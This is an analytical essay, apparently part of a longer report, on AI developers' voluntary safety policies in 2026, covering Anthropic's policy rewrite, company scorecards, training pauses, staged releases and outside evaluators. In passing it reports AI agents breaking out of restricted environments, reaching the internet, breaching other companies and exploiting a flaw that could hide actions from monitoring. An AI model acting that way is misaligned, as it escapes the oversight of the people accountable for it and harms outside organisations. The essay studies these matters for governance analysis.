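Anthropic also doubted that it could keep the promise at higher levels. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky judged that Anthropic might reach the relevant capabilities within two years and could not have the protections ready by then without pausing, possibly for years.

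His last reason is that the promise distorted the company's judgement. If declaring a model dangerous triggers a ruinous requirement, the people assessing it have an incentive to conclude that it isn't dangerous. Williams and Freund agree. They list three things Anthropic could have done: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the exception, or drop it openly and explain why. They prefer the third, though they say their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative and they changed their minds after studying it.

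Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to push companies into preparing safeguards sooner, to give regulators something tested to copy, and to build agreement about the risks. He believes the first worked, because Anthropic became better at stopping people from tricking its models into helping with weapons than it would otherwise have been. He also doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, in which the company attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem and offers to hold back if competitors do. If Karnofsky is right that competitors wouldn't reciprocate even with assurances, the new conditional promises have little practical value.

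### What the critics answered

Many people had understood the original promise as binding. A commenter on Karnofsky's LessWrong post recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic's employees had called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky concedes that this impression was easy to get and that Anthropic is responsible for it. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite mainly as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

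If a first mover can change its promises whenever they become hard to keep, its competitors have less reason to believe the next one, and a conditional pledge only works among companies that believe each other. Karnofsky responds that people should judge each change on its merits, because treating every revision as dishonourable discourages companies from admitting mistakes. He would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version if he had known how people would read it.

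Williams and Freund offer a different criticism. The old promise raised the price of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, because journalists and officials would have noticed. A risk report which concludes that the danger is unacceptable, and then explains why the company is going ahead anyway, won't provoke the same reaction. They also argue that if Anthropic really believes in the collective action problem, it should have campaigned harder for regulation. (Amodei's proposals in the autumn of 2026 went some way towards meeting this objection.)

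The timing of one change also looks suspicious. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that it was becoming increasingly difficult to be confident of this. Two weeks later the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had by then begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, which cover some of the same ground. Karnofsky had also been pressing for the rewrite for about a year, but it still removed the requirement just as it was about to apply.

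Smaller revisions followed the same pattern. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one set of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of others. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level of safeguards, it widened the range of insiders that those safeguards did not have to stop. Each change had a plausible justification, but the requirements still loosened as they came due.

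Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. By the summer, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. The rewrite can't have caused all of this, since OpenAI's exception is ten months older, but it did remove the example of a leading company that claimed it would stop on its own. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was again rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

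### Scoring companies on their promises

Two recent assessments put numbers on how well companies keep their voluntary commitments, and neither is a direct measure of safety.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covers an earlier set of promises, which companies began making to the Biden administration in 2023. It scores each company against its own rubric, based on what the company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

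A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it. The researchers attribute much of this uncertainty to the design of the commitments. The wording was often vague, and the White House created no mechanism to monitor what companies did or to inform the public. Joining the Forum may not have improved any company's conduct, since companies with better records may have been more likely to join.

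The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Four of the indicators concern safety frameworks, and they cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs that process.

| Company | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade | Overall change since winter 2025 |
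|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | None |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Down |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | None |
| Meta | C− | D+ | Up |
| xAI | D | F | Down |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | Down |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | None |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Down |
| Mistral | F | F | New to the index |

xAI, which has a framework, scored only slightly better on frameworks than Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, so its thresholds bound it to nothing. They also criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule its internal safety advisers, and said it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. An earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and what they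 actually did.

The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk, and Axios points out that several of its reviewers are prominent advocates of the same cause. Mistral complained that the method penalises open models, whose users add their own safeguards. Four companies, including Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey, so they probably received less credit for things they do but don't publish. The grades are expert opinions about a mixture of documents and conduct, so they can't show whether a company is safer because it has a policy.

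### The resemblance to Responsible Care

The record so far looks much like the chemical industry's. Companies adopted frontier safety policies quickly once an organisation with some standing made adoption a test of good faith, but compliance has been uneven. A third of the policies never included the most demanding commitment, the promise to pause, and the companies whose conduct matters most have since weakened theirs.

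Unlike the American chemical companies' codes, Anthropic's original promise was specific enough for people to notice when the company removed it, as Panke and Petersohn's work on precise norms would predict. The protests over the rewrite are a sign that some people had come to expect the company to stop. But no public body collects a measure of danger from every AI developer, so a study like King and Lenox's isn't yet possible.

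SB 53 may lead companies to follow their safety frameworks more closely but promise less in them. A company that promised a pause in its framework would risk a penalty for carrying on, while one that promised only to publish its reasoning would not. Anthropic has a separate compliance document, so its own policy can be more ambitious, but a cautious lawyer at another company would advise promising as little as the statute allows.

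## Withheld models and training delays: did rival AI developers follow?

In 2026 the two leading American AI developers held back systems several times without any policy requiring it. Rivals' responses that year are a fairly direct test of premise 2 of the replaceability argument, that rivals act the same whatever the first mover does. The test is rough, because an accident at OpenAI in July alarmed the whole industry at once.

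| Date in 2026 | Who | What they held back or promised | For how long | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | February to June | Part of a lead of several months |
| 4 June | Anthropic | A pause, if other developers verifiably paused too | Never took effect | None |
| July | Over 1,200 employees of AI companies | Nothing; they asked for an international framework | – | None |
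| 18 August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | Not given |
| 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Access for embedded evaluators | Ongoing | Not given |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | "Real competitive cost" |
| 29 September | Six American companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | Ongoing, voluntary | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | "Very substantial in a race" |
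| 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Not given |

### Mythos and the spread of staged release

When Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, it gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Google among them, so one of Anthropic's direct rivals had access from the start. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) counts about 40 organisations at first and about 150 by 2 June, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. On 9 June Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

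According to a critical post on techtrenches.dev, a software developer's blog, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". According to the same post, an unauthorised group got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

Over the following months, rivals began to release models in a similar way. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra, its next flagship, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. By then, Axios reported, both OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first. In November, Google said it would release a cybersecurity version of its new Gemini model only to "trusted defenders", through its own programme.

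Anthropic's example may explain some of this, especially at Google, which had seen the arrangement from the inside. But the companies also had models with similar skills, and by August OpenAI and Anthropic both had to deal with a voluntary federal review of new models. Staged release is also one of the less expensive forms of restraint, because a company that restricts only the most dangerous skills can still sell everything else. Reason points out that a delay before general release also slows rivals who want to copy a model. It is therefore unsurprising that this practice spread first.

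### A call to pause and a letter

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. Anthropic offered to slow down only if its rivals did, so they had little to copy. Fudan University's analysis describes a cool reception. Altman had already called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", and Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the competition or to slow its rivals while it caught its breath. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share listing three days before its call, which encouraged this suspicion.

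The Fudan analysis also argues that frontier development did not slow, and mentions a small Google model released on 3 June and a Meta product from the same week. These are weak evidence, since Google could hardly have responded on 3 June to an essay published the next day. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after the essay, is better evidence.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July drew signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but it did not oblige any company to do anything. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. The signatories asked Washington to back an international framework, which is compatible with OpenAI's position in June that governments should set the pace. OpenAI's support for the letter therefore does not necessarily show that it had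 come round to Anthropic's view within two months.

In between, on 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

### OpenAI stops training, twice

On Friday 14 August, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said a pause would not be necessary if its safeguards were followed. OpenAI announced a pause the next Tuesday. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that for two weeks the company stopped the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release, a stage in which models learn from rewards. The company also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

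Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left OpenAI without it. The company had recently lost its heads of ethics and of safety systems, among others. Freedman's argument is some of the better evidence in 2026 that employees can push a developer towards restraint, although it is one outsider's opinion about why the company acted.

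Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks later, so it appears to have followed OpenAI, the reverse of their usual roles. But Anthropic attributed its pause to incidents with its own models, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's decision also influenced it.

OpenAI's second pause followed another accident, in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. On 28 September it also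 halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

Rivals did not delay their releases when OpenAI paused training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon at about the time training resumed. These releases do not show that either company took advantage of the pause, because both models must have been nearly finished when it began. The 11-day pause was too short for a rival to speed up or slow down its training plans, so the response coefficient for this episode cannot be estimated.

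### Nine hours in September

The quickest response of the year came on Saturday 12 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times:

- At 10 a.m. in New York, Amodei published the first of his two pacing essays.
- An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI, quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right".
- At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier".
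- At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

Three rivals publicly named Amodei or his essay on the same day. This is plainly imitation, and it shows that rivals take notice of one another. But Altman had partly made up his mind before the essay appeared. In an interview recorded the previous day, he said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

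These statements made different promises. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone, and OpenAI said it would match that. Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction without committing their companies to anything. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was not among the four. That night David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

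### Outside evaluators at work

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for checking any promise about pace. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and would report incidents.

METR began its review of Anthropic a month before Amodei's essay, examining internal data and interviewing staff from 12 August to 29 October. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, access for a pilot review earlier in the year. The pledges therefore seem to have extended outside reviews that both companies had already begun, which helps to explain why OpenAI could match Anthropic so quickly.

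Both reviews produced findings that a company would rather not publish:

- At Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.
- At OpenAI, the reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

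Neither review gave the reviewers the full employee-like access that the companies had promised. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, outsiders learned things from these reviews that they could not have learned from a company's own statements. Responsible Care's auditors, by comparison, only confirmed that a company had a system in place.

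The White House accord of 29 September extended a weaker version of the idea to more companies. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It committed Google, Meta and xAI to outside checks, at least on paper, much as the Seoul summit had brought in companies that did not yet have a safety policy. But an auditor hired by the company is much less intrusive than an evaluator who works among its staff, and the accord has no penalty for companies that ignore it.

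### Google, Meta, xAI and China

Google kept releasing models. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks: Argon at the beginning of October, then Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced Neon on 18 November in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, and it replaced Argon, which was only seven weeks old. Google had reason for caution, because Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, which Google disclosed in September after questions from the Wall Street Journal.

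The number of releases is a poor measure of how fast a company's capabilities are growing. Google says that Neon does tasks about three times faster than Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost, but Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, called the gain over Carbon small. Google could also argue that its conduct fits Hassabis's endorsement of pacing, because Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make a model safe, and Google says that Neon has the same protections as Carbon against severe misuse. One weakness of the word "pacing" is that a company can release a model every two weeks and still claim to be doing it.

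Meta and xAI are harder to classify. Both companies signed the accord, Meta's staff signed the July letter, and Musk had endorsed Amodei's essay. Meta also reported an accident in August, when its Muse model reached the internet because of a configuration mistake during a security test and hacked another company. None of these steps required either company to train its models more slowly.

Berkowitz wrote in mid-September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. The Fudan analysis, from June, is a Chinese academic reading and doesn't represent any developer's position. It treats Anthropic's call for a pause largely as part of the company's preparations for a share listing. It also objects that companies can train models secretly in private data centres, that thousands of start-ups and open-source groups would remain outside any agreement, and that the technology would probably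 pass through several generations while governments negotiated. It concludes that an arrangement would be viable only if both the United States and China took part, as Anthropic had said.

The American and Chinese governments have made some progress, including a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei applauds. But he accepts that China limits what American restraint can do. In September he wrote that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if American companies slow down by more than their lead, which he puts at rarely more than six to twelve months.

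### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks to tighten safety* reports that Anthropic had moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving "over 100 more". The company had also paused the general release of some newer models, which Amodei said had caused "costly delays".

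Amodei said that no accident or specific concern prompted the decision. If so, it is the strongest candidate so far for a case of a developer acting on a norm, since the pauses in August and September followed accidents. He also added a rule that no rival had. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research are exempt. The rule addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with less and less human involvement.

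A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman propose a limit on superintelligence. They also write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and they did not announce a delay or a waiting period. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already presented the main idea on 22 November, although the essay resembles a reply to Amodei. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI would rely on an agreement between developers, while Amodei wants a law.

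NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports a complaint in OpenAI's essay that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Granovetter's model predicts this difficulty, because a company can't respond to restraint that it can't see. OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the commercial sensitivity. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and it misses improvements that come from teaching a model to reason step by step.

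### Was the delay real?

The developer behind techtrenches.dev doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides whether it has made enough progress. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied by January, but that also depends on Anthropic's own judgement.

Anthropic had already told investors about the delay five weeks before the decision was presented as an example of leadership. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, the company said it had "recently" decided to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". It listed this among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors.

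The prospectus strengthens the case that the delay was real, though. Companies can be sued for false statements in a prospectus, so the blog accepts that Anthropic did move something. The filing also rules out the possibility that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay. But it can't show that the training would otherwise have started in November, which matters most for deciding how much the company gave up.

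The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. On the day of the essay, the shares rose by 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors saw the delay as a minor sacrifice, because they already knew about it from the prospectus, and an important share index added the company the same day, which forced some funds to buy.

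Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before the listing. According to the blog, the products that bring in money this quarter came out on schedule. Delaying pretraining affects products that customers would see much later, so the loss may come in 2027.

A leaked draft law raises a different doubt, about whether Anthropic asks for the same rules in private as in public. In October, Politico reported on a bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional staff. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules, though two days after the report an Anthropic policy official said the company would change that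 part. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more, including a regulator that can block dangerous models and federal minimum standards that states can add to. Either Anthropic changed its mind under criticism or it was asking for less in private than in public, and the latter would make its public restraint less persuasive to rivals.

### How much time did it buy?

Even people who believe in the delay disagree about its size. Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, measures something else, which is how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, models the future course of AI development, and its estimates are medians of wide ranges:

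| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The model estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining slows progress by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep improving methods during the delay, and the next training run will benefit from those improvements. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every model and limits the use of AI to speed up research.

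Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and worth practising, but wants a longer one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would lead to a system that Anthropic could no longer control, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days, and he thinks the true number of generations may be smaller. He wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whether or not anyone else does.

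Amodei proposes a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, but only as a law for all frontier companies. Häggström objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. Amodei's reason for not doing so follows from his figures about the race, since a company two or three months ahead would use up its whole lead on a single 90-day wait. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and a "first small step", and writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". techtrenches.dev considers this distrust of self-regulation the best argument against the 14-day rule, since Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work and hasn't said that anyone will check.

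Anthropic's answer to the general problem of trust is embedded evaluators, who could compare the company's training schedule with its public statements and check which jobs used a new model during its first 14 days. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could also judge where safety research ends and capability research begins. Giving evaluators those records and letting them publish a yes or no would remove much of the doubt without revealing secrets.

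### Imitation or a shared fright?

All this restraint might have had little to do with imitation, since each developer may have been responding to its own accident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the accidents in order. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 test runs had shown Claude breaking into three organisations. Meta reported its accident on 5 August and Google on 18 September.

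This explains the summer's events fairly well. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause, and OpenAI's September pause followed another escape. Even Amodei, the first mover, cited the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for his September essay. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

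The explanation fits poorly with events at the beginning and end of the year. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April and called for a coordinated pause in June, before anyone knew of the attack, and it says that no accident prompted its November delay. The explanation also fits poorly with Google, which had an accident of its own and then released four models in seven weeks. A shock can make every company more willing to act without determining what each one does.

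Some kinds of evidence would favour imitation over a shared fright:

- A rival holds back although it has had no accident recently.
- It copies a particular detail that it could easily have done differently, such as a 14-day wait.
- It gives the first mover's example as a reason, as Motorola's followers did with landmine parts.
- It accepts a real loss, and keeps to the restraint after the headlines stop.

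OpenAI's pledge on evaluators meets the second and third criteria, because OpenAI promised the same kind of access right after Anthropic did and said it was matching Anthropic. The statements of 12 September meet the third but cost nothing. OpenAI's training pauses meet only the cost criterion.

Anthropic's advocacy and the accidents probably worked together. Anthropic had argued for restraint for months, so when the accidents came, the other companies could adopt its terms and its proposal. In Granovetter's terms, the accidents may have lowered several companies' thresholds for acting, and Anthropic's September commitment then gave OpenAI one rival to follow. If so, Anthropic affected which kind of restraint spread and how soon, while the accidents explain most of the companies' willingness to adopt it.

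Companies copied one another's language, use of outside evaluators and staged releases, but they did not copy slower growth in capabilities. OpenAI stopped some training twice and Anthropic did so once, but these pauses were temporary and followed the companies' own accidents. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests how much a slowdown would have to offset. That finding mostly covers the period before the delay took effect, so it doesn't show that pacing failed. No rival has publicly copied either of the November measures, the only ones in the table that were designed to slow capability growth and weren't prompted by an accident.

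By the beginning of December, rivals had only had a few days to respond, and training plans take months to change. Their response will be easier to judge after January, when Anthropic must either start training or extend its delay. If OpenAI or Google adopts a waiting period before any law requires one, it will be the first rival to copy a restraint on the growth of capabilities. If Anthropic starts on schedule and publishes nothing about what the six weeks achieved, the next developer to consider a delay will have less reason to expect anyone to notice.
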